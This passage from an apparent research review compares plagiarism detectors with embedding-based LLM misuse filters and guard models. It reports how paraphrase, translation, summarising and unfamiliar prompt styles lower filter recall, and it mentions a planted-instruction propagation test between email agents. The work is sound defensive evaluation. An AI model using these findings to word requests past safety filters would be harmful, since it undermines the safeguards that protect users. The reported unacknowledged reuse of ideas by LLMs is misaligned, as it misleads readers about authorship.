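To demonstrate the flaw, Belyy and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude program. It finds the sentence in the suspicious document that shares the largest proportion of its words with the article. If that proportion is above three quarters, the program reports the sentence and the whole article. The researchers also devised a corrected measure, which on these data amounts to counting only the summary. The table compares the two measures on one of PAN's test sets.

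| Detector | PAN recall | PAN plagdet | Corrected recall | Corrected plagdet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Perez 2014 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Brlek 2016 (word embeddings) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sanchez-Perez 2018 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| One-sentence program | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The crude program had the highest plagdet score under PAN's measure but by far the lowest under the corrected one. The real detectors scored higher after the correction. The 2014 winner found 64% of the summarised text, up from 42% under PAN's measure, and a 2018 version with automatically tuned settings found 91%. Summaries therefore seem to be much less of an obstacle than the 2014 results suggest, at least when the detector has already been given the right article.

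The crude program is also more useful than its corrected score implies, because a filter only has to detect a disguised text, not mark all of it. The recall figures and average lengths imply that the program found a sentence in almost nine out of ten summaries, and its precision was 0.96. It probably succeeded because it measures how much of a short sentence is contained in a long article, wherever the words occur, so it doesn't need a matching sentence. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it lowers the score for everything in the article that the summary leaves out. But checking for containment this way works only if the stored text is the longer one, so it would help much less with a long request that contains the substance of a one-line exemplar, unless the filter reversed the comparison.

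### Reuse of ideas

A summary still follows its source, but someone can also take only the idea, such as a method or an argument, and write a new text around it. PAN's usual method of planting passages can't test for this, because there may be no passage to mark. Judging such cases requires people who know the field.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to examine 50 research documents written by language models. Of these, 36 were new proposals on the experts' own subjects, and the other 14 were examples that the developers of two research-writing systems had published as demonstrations. In one of those earlier projects, reviewers had rated the model's proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead asked their experts to assume plagiarism and search for the source.

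They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to a part of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism and checked with the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. In another six cases the authors could not be reached, and including these would bring the total to 36%. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples.

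In one of these, the proposal uses the term "resonance graph" for what the source paper calls a "weighted adjacency matrix". Each element of the proposed method has a counterpart in the paper, under a different name and in a different arrangement. The technical terms that BM25 relies on also differ.

The 24% figure may be too high, because the experts were told to find plagiarism and may have seen it too readily. In four cases, the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts also had limited time and probably missed some sources. The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether models borrow ideas more often than researchers do.

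Software detected very little of this reuse. The system that wrote the 36 proposals had a built-in plagiarism check, which searched for related papers and used a language model to compare them with each proposal. The check discarded only about 1% of proposals, and it passed documents that later scored 5. When Gupta and Pruthi gave the 12 confirmed cases to Turnitin, it identified none of the sources. OpenScholar, a research tool that searches passage embeddings from 45 million papers, listed the true source for only one of the 12.

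Twelve cases are too few for a proper test, so Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 disguised proposals, each based on a single known paper. They then tested two language models as detectors in three ways:

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

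Turnitin and OpenScholar, tested on 36 of the proposals, found none. All the test proposals were plagiarised, so the percentages measure recall but not false alarms, and a model that labelled every pair as similar would have scored 100% in the first row.

With that reservation, the gap between the first two rows suggests that finding the source is the harder part. Once a model has both texts, it can usually recognise a shared idea. A misuse filter already has its exemplars, so this result is more encouraging for filters than for plagiarism detectors. But the successful method had a language model read both texts together, and exemplar matching is meant to avoid the cost of doing that. OpenScholar's failure suggests that embeddings may be poor at finding reused ideas, although its developers did not design it to detect plagiarism.

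### Citations and program code

Some detectors compare features that a writer is less likely to change than the wording. In the early 2010s, Bela Gipp and colleagues developed detectors that compare the references in academic papers. If one paper cites works A, B, C and D in that order, and another cites A, X, B, C, Y and D, the two share a sequence of four citations. Translating or paraphrasing the text between the references leaves the sequence intact. Shared references to famous works are weak evidence of copying, because many papers in the field cite them, but a long run of obscure ones in the same order is unlikely to be a coincidence.

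Citation matching fails when the references are missing or replaced. The documents in Gupta and Pruthi's study did not acknowledge their sources. When the researchers asked models to add citations in a small trial, the models mostly cited a few well-known papers. Requests to a chatbot rarely cite anything, so a misuse filter can't use citation matching directly.

Source code offers more structure to compare. Suppose one student's program sets a variable called "total" to zero, then goes through a list of prices and adds each to the total. Another student hands in the same program with the variable renamed "s" and new comments on every line. JPlag, a detector that many universities use for programming assignments, discards names and comments and turns each program into a sequence of tokens, which are labels for its structural elements. Both programs become "assignment, start of loop, assignment,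 end of loop", so they match exactly. JPlag then uses greedy string tiling, the algorithm that Alvi's detector applies to words, to find the longest shared runs of tokens.

Restructuring can defeat this method too, because swapping two lines that don't depend on each other, or inserting a line that does nothing, breaks up the shared runs. In 2024, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where JPlag originated, published a remedy. Before comparing programs, the detector determines which statements depend on which, removes those that cannot affect the result, and puts independent ones in a standard order. Programs that differ only in these ways then have the same token sequence.

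This is possible because a programming language has exact rules about what a statement does and when two statements can be swapped. English has no such rules, so a filter can't reliably identify which sentences of a request are padding, or put the rest in a standard order, without first understanding what the request is for. The method could still help when a request contains code, but people usually ask for a program by describing it in words.

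### When a restructured text becomes a new one

Restructuring can go so far that no trace of the source is left for a detector to find. PAN's organisers ran into this problem in 2026. They had selected their main collection for recoverable traces of the sources, but for one of its 200 papers, no method found any source. The paper was about digital health tools and mental well-being, while its two sources dealt with turning stories into videos and with a type of image-recognition model. The language model had apparently generated the paper without using its sources.

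Greiner-Petter and colleagues had not selected the second collection in this way, and it contained more papers on which every method failed. They ask whether some of these papers still hold enough source material to count as plagiarism. They had no clear answer, so they did not use the collection for the main ranking. A missed source in this collection may therefore reflect a wrong label rather than a detector error.

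Guo and colleagues tested how their score changes as source material is removed. They took 300 pairs of papers from PAN 2025 and replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the reused source passages with unrelated news text. The plagiarised text became easier to predict as they kept more of the real source, while the predictability of text that was not plagiarised barely changed. The score therefore measures how much a text depends on a source, and someone still has to decide how much dependence to allow.

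That limit is hard to set, as their test on news articles about the same event illustrates. They treated every pair of articles as independent, so any pair flagged as reuse counted as a false alarm.

| Method | Share of same-event pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 71% |
| Average gain in predictability | 63% |
| Shared four-word runs | 32% |
| Share of words with a positive gain | 9% |
| Classifier using the distribution of gains | 0.125% |

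The classifier calibrated for this test had the lowest rate, flagging two of 1,600 pairs. The average gain, which gave a recall of 0.97 on the PAN 2025 pairs, flagged nearly two thirds of the news articles. A detector can therefore recognise reuse very well in one collection and still mistake a shared subject for reuse in another. The labels are also uncertain, because newspapers often adapt the same agency report. Some of the articles that share four-word runs may well have a common source, in which case a method that flags almost nothing is missing real reuse.

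Alvi built 50 test cases from pairs of English retellings of the Grimm brothers' stories. In one version of a tale, a poor woman puts leftover food "in her jars to take home", and in the other she puts it in a basket. The writers may not have copied each other, since both were retelling a German original. Alvi still counts the pairs as simulated plagiarism, and several of PAN's detectors matched them. A misuse filter would need to match the two versions whether or not that label is fair.

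In their overview of the 2025 task, PAN's organisers (Greiner-Petter and colleagues) predict fewer cases in which a detector can simply pair a passage with its source. They say detectors will have to use similarities of structure, ideas and chains of reasoning instead. So far this is mostly a plan, since the 2026 task still required detectors to find source documents, and the best ones did so by matching sentences and words. PAN also introduced a task on written-out reasoning that year, but Bevendorff and colleagues describe its aims as detecting where the reasoning came from and whether it is safe, which is different from recognising one author's argument in another's text.

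Filters must likewise distinguish a restructured version of an exemplar from a new request on the same subject. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that an exemplar is a request for a plan to restore a wooden dinghy, with a list of materials and drying times. "How do I restore an old wooden dinghy?" is a shorter request for much the same thing. "Why did builders stop making wooden dinghies?" is a new request. "Which varnish suits old boats?" is harder to classify because it covers only one part of the plan. Whether a filter should block such a request depends on which part of the exemplar makes it harmful, and a single similarity score doesn't contain that information.

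## What tests of exemplar-matching misuse filters have found

Researchers have published few tests of filters that match requests against harmful examples. The most detailed appears to be by Alanova and colleagues, whose filter blocks any request that comes close enough to one of 13,811 English exemplars. They ran it on four sets of prompts, in English and in Russian, Chinese and Arabic translation, with three embedding models. Their results show how much recall falls when the language changes and when the kind of request changes, though some of the paper's figures are inconsistent with each other.

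### Four benchmarks, four languages

All four benchmarks mix harmful and harmless prompts. Benchmark 1 comes from the same public dataset as the exemplars, and Benchmark 2 from a separate collection called SafeGuard. Most of the attacks in both follow a few familiar templates. Benchmark 3 is JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Benchmark 4 is Aegis 2.0, a collection from Nvidia that covers many kinds of unsafe content and is the most varied of the four.

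The researchers translated the prompts with Google Translate and with M2M100, an open translation model from Facebook, and did not correct any mistakes. The table shows recall when the filter flags about 1% of harmless prompts. The ranges cover all three languages and both translation systems.

| Benchmark | BGE-M3, English | BGE-M3, translated | E5 large, English | E5 large, translated | Jina v3, English | Jina v3, translated |
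|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same source as the exemplars) | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% | 24.4% | 4.8–17.0% | 12.4% | 7.0–10.1% |
| 2 (SafeGuard) | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% | 95.2% | 74.8–82.8% | 93.8% | 79.3–91.3% |
| 3 (JailbreakBench) | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% | 15.0% | 5.0–10.0% | 19.0% | 6.0–16.0% |
| 4 (Aegis 2.0) | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% | 3.9% | 1.7–6.4% | 3.8% | 3.9–7.3% |

With BGE-M3, translation lowered recall on Benchmark 2 by 4 to 13 percentage points. Within the same language, recall was 89 points lower on Benchmark 4 than on Benchmark 2. A filter that flagged 1% of prompts at random would catch 1% of the harmful ones, so a recall of 3.3% on Benchmark 4 is only slightly better than chance. No embedding model did much better on that benchmark in any language.

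Variety therefore reduced the filter's performance far more than translation did, at least for machine translation into three languages with plenty of written text. The test provides little evidence about people who write their own requests in those languages.

The choice of embedding model mattered most where the filter was already weak. When M2M100 translated Benchmark 1's harmful prompts into Chinese, the filter caught 21.6% of them with BGE-M3 embeddings and 4.8% with E5 embeddings.

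These figures also somewhat overstate how well the filters would work in practice, because the researchers set a different threshold for each benchmark and language. In English, BGE-M3 needed a threshold of about 0.68 to keep false positives at 1% on Benchmark 2, but about 0.80 on Benchmarks 3 and 4. An operator receives all these kinds of request mixed together and usually applies one threshold to them. Setting it at 0.80 to limit false positives on harmless prompts like those in Benchmark 4 would reduce recall on Benchmark 2 below 91.9%.

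### Low recall from two different causes

In another of the paper's experiments, Alanova and colleagues ran the filter at a single threshold with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the exemplars. The English results are consistent with a threshold of about 0.66, the value they recommend for every language.

| Benchmark (English) | Recall, a quarter of the exemplars | False positives, a quarter | Recall, all exemplars | False positives, all |
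|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 63.2% | 98.1% | 80.1% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 0.7% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 62.0% | 28.0% | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 5.5% | 28.8% | 11.8% |

Recall was low on both Benchmark 1 and Benchmark 4 in the earlier table, but this table suggests that the reasons differ. On Benchmark 1, nearly all the harmful prompts are close to an exemplar, as expected for prompts from the same dataset. But most of the harmless prompts are close to one too, so a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them also misses most of the attacks. On Benchmark 4, the filter has little to match the harmful prompts against, because 71% of them are not close to any exemplar, even at the looser threshold.

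Adding exemplars helps with only one of these problems. On Benchmark 2, four times as many exemplars raised recall by 12 points and the false positive rate by about one point. On Benchmark 1, the same increase raised recall by 3 points and the false positive rate by 17, because recall was already near its maximum while many harmless prompts were not yet being flagged. On Benchmark 4, recall rose by 12 points, but the false positive rate doubled. Since the threshold stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show whether adding exemplars is a better way to raise recall than keeping fewer and lowering the threshold.

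A single threshold also produces different error rates in different languages. With all the exemplars, the filter flagged 80% of the harmless prompts on Benchmark 1 in English, but 29% when M2M100 translated them into Arabic. Recall also fell, from 98% to 70%. Translation lowers the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts, so an operator who tunes the threshold on English will miss more attacks and refuse fewer harmless prompts in other languages.

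### Figures that contradict each other

The recommended threshold of 0.66 is puzzling. Alanova and colleagues say they chose it so that the filter would flag about 1% of harmless held-out prompts from the dataset that supplied the exemplars. But Benchmark 1 comes from the same dataset, and there the threshold had to be 0.79 for the filter to flag close to 1% of harmless English prompts. A threshold of 0.66 suits Benchmark 2 much better.

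Two of the paper's tables also give different AUROCs for BGE-M3 in what seems to be the same setting. For the translated versions of Benchmark 2, one gives 0.847 to 0.884 and the other 0.977 to 0.991. The paper's other results show that the lower figures cannot be right if the data are the same. The AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. For Chinese from Google Translate, the filter reached 94.7% recall at a 3.6% false positive rate, and recall cannot fall as the false positive rate rises. The area must therefore be at least 0.947 × 0.964, or about 0.91, which rules out the 0.884 in the first table.

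The paper reports two different AUROCs for Benchmark 3 in English, 0.618 and 0.719. It also reports two different recall figures for this benchmark at a threshold of about 0.71, 41% and 56%, so it probably mixes results from two runs.

The experiment on the number of exemplars has a similar flaw. On Benchmark 2, for Russian text from M2M100, recall falls from 74.5% with three quarters of the exemplars to 70.9% with all of them. Adding exemplars can't lower recall at a fixed threshold, so the threshold must have been stricter for the full set in that language. The English figures in the table above don't show this problem.

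The results for successful attacks are the least reliable. The researchers sent the harmful prompts to three language models, with and without the filter, and counted how often the models gave a harmful answer. On average, the filter cut successful attacks by 96.2% on Benchmark 1, 50.0% on Benchmark 2, 43.7% on Benchmark 3 and 18.6% on Benchmark 4.

Despite the 96.2% result, the filter caught only 20% to 26% of the attacks on Benchmark 1 at a false positive rate of 1%. The success rates imply that only 4 to 14 of the 500 translated prompts got past the filter. To block that many, it must have used a much lower threshold than the one that gives a 1% false positive rate. In English, the threshold that caught 98% of the harmful prompts also flagged 80% of the harmless ones, and the translated prompts would have needed an even lower one.

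Some of the counts also look like copying errors. For Arabic text from M2M100 on Benchmark 1, the paper lists 161 successful attacks without the filter and 7 with it for both Llama 3.2 and GPT-3.5. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same pair of counts, yet identical pairs appear several times.

If the counts for Benchmark 2 are sound, the filter also tended to miss the attacks that were more likely to succeed. With the Qwen3 model and Russian prompts from M2M100, it blocked about 72% of the attacks but reduced the successful ones by only 53%. Without the filter, 19% of all attacks succeeded. Among the attacks that passed the filter, 31% succeeded. Most other combinations on this benchmark show the same pattern. Perhaps prompts that look unlike familiar attacks also get past the target model's own safety training more easily. If so, a filter's recall overstates how much harm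 it prevents.

None of these errors affects the main contrast, which is that results for Benchmark 2 are far better than those for Benchmark 4 in every table and with every embedding model.

### Matching permitted questions instead of harmful ones

A filter can also store examples of what it should allow. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi tested this design in 2026 for a chatbot that answers questions about Japan's export controls (*Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*). The chatbot's operators want it to refuse all other requests, partly because every answer costs money.

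The Hokkaido University researchers averaged the embeddings of 86 permitted questions into one point, called a centroid. The filter refuses any question whose cosine similarity to the centroid is below a threshold. They set the threshold to give the fewest errors on those 86 questions and 86 unrelated ones. For comparison, they used the same questions to train a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of embeddings.

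They then tested both filters on unrelated questions, some of them dangerous, to which they had added one to five technical terms from export control. These terms make a question look more relevant to the chatbot. This table shows the share of 336 such questions that each filter correctly refused.

| Embedding model | Centroid, one term | Centroid, five terms | Classifier, one term | Classifier, five terms |
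|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-multilingual-Gemma2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
| Japanese BERT | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| BGE-M3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.6% |
| Multilingual E5 large instruct | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |

With four of the five embedding models, the classifier refused more of the questions than the centroid filter did, whether they contained one added keyword or five. The centroid filter resisted added keywords better only with the largest model, Gemma2, although Rzepka and colleagues conclude that it is the more resistant of the two. They suggest that added keywords move a question away from the tight cluster of permitted ones. That might explain the result for Gemma2, but with the other models the keywords generally moved questions closer to the centroid.

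The near-perfect score for Gemma2 doesn't measure wrong refusals, and a filter that refused every question would score 100% on the same test. The researchers report no rate of wrongly refused permitted questions, and they had used all 86 of their permitted questions to build the filter, leaving none to test it on. If extra technical terms do push a question away from the centroid, the filter might also refuse a genuine question that mentions several regulated items.

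A separate test used 34 unrelated questions translated into English. The centroid filter refused all of them with three of the embedding models, 82% with BGE-M3 and 79% with Sentence-BERT. One of those three models was trained only on Japanese. It probably places all English text far from the permitted questions, in which case the filter would also refuse an English speaker's question about export controls.

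The result shows an advantage of storing permitted examples. Such a filter refuses requests it doesn't recognise, whereas a filter that stores harmful examples lets them through. Storing permitted examples suits a chatbot with one narrow subject, but a general assistant receives too many kinds of harmless request for a short list to represent.

### Trained filters on plain and unfamiliar requests

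Tests of trained filters help show whether unfamiliar requests are a particular weakness of matching or are hard for any filter that learns from examples.

The better trained filters do well on plain harmful requests. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired 417 harmful prompts from existing benchmarks with harmless prompts on the same topics. Across six filters, recall ranged from 47% to 100% and the false positive rate from 5% to 100%. Meta's LlamaGuard caught 96% of the harmful prompts and flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's moderation service caught 77% and flagged 5%. The false alarms were often historical or medical questions that contained a sensitive term, so these filters also flag harmless requests because they share a subject with harmful ones, though much less often than the matching filter did on Benchmark 1.

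Meta's PromptGuard was the filter with a recall of 100%, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. Alanova and colleagues apparently used it as one of the two models that checked the exemplars in their English codebook, and an unsafe rating from either model was enough to keep a prompt. If PromptGuard rates nearly everything unsafe, the check removed very little. Some of the exemplars may then be harmless prompts mislabeled as unsafe, which would explain part of the 80% false positive rate.

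Xin and colleagues also tested disguised versions of the harmful prompts and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every kind of disguise. With PromptGuard included, that standard is easy to meet. But OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model among the six filters, also detected most of the disguised prompts and flagged only 14% of the harmless prompts.

These prompts came from public benchmarks, which the filters' developers may have used in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2%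 to 49.7%.

These figures measure accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts together, and the mix differed between the two sets. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so even a model that allowed everything would have scored much lower on the new set. Qwen3Guard's recall on harmful prompts, calculated from the published totals, fell from about 90% to about a third, so the mix alone doesn't explain its drop in accuracy. Granite Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets.

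Even so, the fall cannot all be due to novelty. The new prompts conceal their purpose more than many of the public ones do. There are also only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about 8 points.

### Whole datasets held back

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar data more systematically. Fomin collected 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, about 105,000 in all, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal state as it processed each prompt. The AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary testing, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested the classifier on it. The drop was similar or larger with three other language models.

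Part of the reason is that each dataset has its own recognisable style. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with at least 86% accuracy. Text embeddings also reflect these styles, with an average similarity of 0.64 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.55 between prompts from different ones. A matching filter will therefore tend to rate test prompts as closer to its exemplars when both come from the same dataset.

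Fomin's data include SafeGuard, the source of Benchmark 2. A classifier trained without any SafeGuard data was still 96.7% accurate on it, barely below the 97.9% of a classifier trained with it. Benchmark 2 therefore seems to be an easy test for almost any filter built with examples of similar attacks, and the matching filter's 91.9% recall there is weak evidence of how it would do on harder tests. Accuracy on a dataset closely related to the source of Benchmark 1 fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin left that dataset out of training.

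Detection of plain harmful requests fell the most when the training data lacked related examples. Fomin's classifiers caught 71% of these requests on average when one of the two datasets containing them was held out of training, but only 45% when both were, even though tens of thousands of other attacks remained in the training data. Examples of one kind of misuse evidently help only a little in detecting another. The same problem probably explains the poor results on Benchmark 4, where exemplars of template-like attacks had to match a much wider range of harmful content.

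Fomin also tested a method closer to exemplar matching, which compares a prompt with the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one. When each dataset was held back in turn, this method was 76% accurate and the trained classifier was 82% accurate. Training therefore helps somewhat on unfamiliar data but doesn't remove the problem.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that an embedding-based classifier caught every prompt that used either of two kinds of disguise absent from its training data, but none of the 60 prompts that used a third kind. Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60, though a threshold that low is useful only if very few harmless prompts score above it.

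The other test, in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), was of a detector for requests that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers held back each of four families of attack in turn. Average recall on the held-back family was 99.98%, with no false positives. However, all four families have the same aim, so the detector already had many examples of requests for the same thing, which made the task much easier than recognising a kind of harm with no examples.

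### Rewording tested without novelty

In most of these tests, the unfamiliar prompts differ from the known ones in both wording and content. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) changed only the wording. They had a language model paraphrase a set of texts, then checked whether six guard models gave the paraphrases the same verdict as the originals. Of the texts a guard model first rated clearly unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Of those first rated clearly safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe.

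These are not miss rates for a single rewording. If a text has ten paraphrases and each has an independent 10% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Odds like these apply only to someone who can keep trying. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. In a standard test, the small language model used to check them was right about only 64% of the pairs it accepted, although stricter settings raised this above 90%. The texts were also chatbot answers, so results for requests might differ.

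Still, the study shows that rewording alone can change a trained filter's decision, even when the filter had classified the original with high confidence. The closest equivalent for exemplar matching is API7's vendor test, in which all five embedding models caught every near paraphrase.

The English codebook study cannot separate the two effects because the benchmarks don't record coverage, the share of harmful requests for which the filter has an exemplar of the same underlying request. When a prompt in Benchmark 4 scores below the threshold, the filter may have an exemplar of the same request in different words, or it may have nothing similar. To find out which, someone would have to search the 13,811 exemplars for a counterpart to each missed prompt.

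## Can plagiarism results predict how often a filter misses?

PAN's tests isolate the effect of a disguise, because the organisers supply the source and vary how they alter the passage. It is therefore tempting to borrow their figures for filters. The best detector of 2014 recovered 41% of summarised text, and perhaps a filter would catch about 41% of requests that condense an exemplar. That inference needs five premises:

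- The filter decides in the same way as the plagiarism detector.
- People disguise requests in the same ways as PAN's organisers disguise passages.
- The operator knows how common each disguise is.
- The two systems use comparable thresholds, and so raise false alarms at similar rates.
- The filter holds an exemplar of the request.

### A worked estimate

If all five premises held, a short formula would give the share of harmful requests that the filter catches:

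caught share = c × Σ(w × r)

Here c is coverage, the share of harmful requests that have an exemplar. For each disguise, w is the share of requests that use it and r is the recall on it. Σ sums w × r over all disguises. The table combines invented values of w with the recall figures that Potthast and colleagues reported for the 2014 winner and for PAN's simple baseline.

| Disguise | Invented weight | Winner's recall | Baseline's recall |
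|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random obfuscation | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Translation and back | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Summary | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

If every request had a matching known example, a filter as good as the winner would catch 82% of requests and one like the baseline 43%. If only half had one, the figures would drop to 41% and 21%. These results depend on the weights, which are illustrative. If every request had a match but only 10% were undisguised and 50% were summaries, the winner's catch rate would fall from 82% to 65% and the baseline's from 43% to 14%.

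Coverage limits the share of harmful requests a filter can catch, however good its matching is. At a coverage of 0.5, a perfect matcher would catch 50% of harmful requests, only 9 points more than the winner. Raising coverage to 0.7 while keeping the winner's recall would increase the share caught to 57%.

The formula assumes that a request without an exemplar always gets through, but some will resemble an exemplar of something else. If the filter flags a share q of all requests without an exemplar, the total share flagged rises by (1 − c) × q, which is half a percentage point when c is 0.5 and q is 1%. q may be higher than that, because many harmful prompts share a template even when they ask for different things.

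### Similar rules, different texts

The 2014 winner and a filter that matches requests against known examples both compare a similarity score with a threshold. However, the winner scores pairs of sentences by the words they share, while a filter usually scores whole requests by their embeddings.

Semantic caches resemble misuse filters more closely. A semantic cache saves a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. It applies the same nearest-neighbour rule as a filter to the same kind of text. Reusing the wrong answer corresponds to a false alarm, and failing to reuse a suitable one corresponds to a miss. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "What's the word on my dog having honey?" and "Can my dog have honey?" The same answer suits both questions, but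 their similarity can fall below a cautious threshold.

*TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) measured wrong matches and missed duplicates on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. At a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the matches were wrong. At 0.97, one version of the cache had only 3% wrong matches, but it found only about 20% of the duplicates. Nobody had disguised these questions, so ordinary differences in wording are enough to cause many misses when the threshold is strict.

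Requests are also shorter than most plagiarised passages. In PAN's 2010 competition, no detector recovered more than 40% of the text in passages of 50 to 150 words, and many chatbot requests are shorter still. This difference matters a lot for a filter that matches words, but less for one that compares embeddings, which don't need any phrase to survive rewording. Singh and colleagues describe semantic caches as especially effective for short and medium prompts.

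A detector's error rates can change drastically on a new task. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a detector that combines three measures of how much two texts overlap. It is meant to detect when an AI agent copies a planted instruction from an old email into its reply, where the instruction could influence the next agent. On its own test set, DonkeyRail flagged all 1,495 positive cases and 1.9% of the negative ones.

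Xiao then planted several forms of a harmless instruction to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. A reply counted as a real case only if the next two agents both added seven. DonkeyRail caught 11 of the 19 real cases and also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Nearly all the false alarms were replies to users who had asked for a quotation or a reused template.

The definition of a positive case had changed along with the texts. DonkeyRail's test set counted a reply as positive if it contained a particular phrase, whereas Xiao looked at what later agents did. Plagiarism benchmarks and filters also define a positive case differently. PAN's labels record whether one text came from another, while a filter's operator needs to know whether two requests ask for the same thing.

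Xiao proves that a perfect score against one label guarantees nothing about the other. Suppose a detector's scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the benchmark counts every text above 0.5 as a match. The detector's AUROC on the benchmark is then 1. Now suppose the label that really matters agrees with the benchmark's label in a share a of cases, at random. The chance that the detector ranks a true match above a true non-match is:

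a² + ½ × a(1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)a = a

The a² term is the chance that the match scores above 0.5 and the non-match below it. The other terms cover pairs that fall in the same half of the scale, which the detector ranks correctly half the time. If the labels agree in 80% of cases, the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.8, and if they agree in half, the detector does no better than guessing. This calculation gives a reason not to assume that rates from plagiarism detection carry over to filters, but it doesn't estimate how much worse a filter would do, because real disagreements are unlikely to be random.

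### Which disguises people use, and what they cost

PAN's organisers chose their own mix of disguises, and the filter tests used public collections of prompts. Neither shows what mix of disguises a filter would face in actual use.

PAN's categories also omit what may be the most common case, in which a person who has never seen the exemplar asks for the same thing in their own words. Suppose half of the covered requests are like this, and the other half follow the invented weights above. The winner's 82% then falls to 41% if the filter catches none of the independently worded requests, or rises to 91% if it catches them all. With coverage of 0.5, those figures become 21% and 46%.

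The estimate is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores how disguising a request can make the answer less useful. A plagiarist only needs text that a reader will accept, but a disguised request must still convey what the person wants. PAN's random obfuscation often destroys a passage's meaning, and condensing a request removes details. In the earlier dinghy example, "How do I look after an old boat?" might score too low to match the exemplar, but the answer is unlikely to include the list of materials and drying times that the person wanted. The formula would still count this as a complete miss.

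The evidence is mixed on how much disguising a request disadvantages the user. Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words with synonyms to make attack prompts less similar to the stored examples. More of the prompts then got past the example store, but the system's input checks together caught a larger share, because a second check looks for known strategies instead of similar prompts. Changing a request to avoid one check can evidently make it easier for another to catch.

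Alanova and colleagues' counts of successful attacks are evidence against the idea that translation makes a request useless. On Benchmark 1, the Qwen3 model gave harmful answers to 14 of 500 prompts in English, but to between 36 and 214 of 500 in translation. These figures may not be exact, because some of the paper's attack counts look like copying errors.

### False alarms in a large store

PAN gives a detector one suspicious document and one possible source. A filter compares each request with everything it stores, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. If each of N exemplars matches a harmless request by accident with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one matches is:

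1 − (1 − p)^N

Alanova and colleagues' codebook has 13,811 exemplars. If p, the chance of wrongly matching a harmless request to any one exemplar, is one in a million, a filter using all of them would refuse about 1.4% of harmless requests. To keep that rate at 1%, p would have to be about 0.73 in a million, or a tenth of that with ten times as many exemplars.

Real exemplars are not independent, and false positives grow more slowly than the formula predicts. The next table compares the false positive rates measured with the full codebook with those the formula predicts from the rates measured with a quarter of it.

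| Benchmark (English) | A quarter of the exemplars, measured | All exemplars, predicted | All exemplars, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 98% | 80.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 73% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 20% | 11.8% |

Many exemplars resemble each other, so a harmless request that matches one often matches several, while other harmless requests match none. Adding exemplars similar to existing ones therefore causes few new false alarms. Even so, the measured false-alarm rate about doubled on Benchmarks 3 and 4 and rose more steeply on Benchmark 2.

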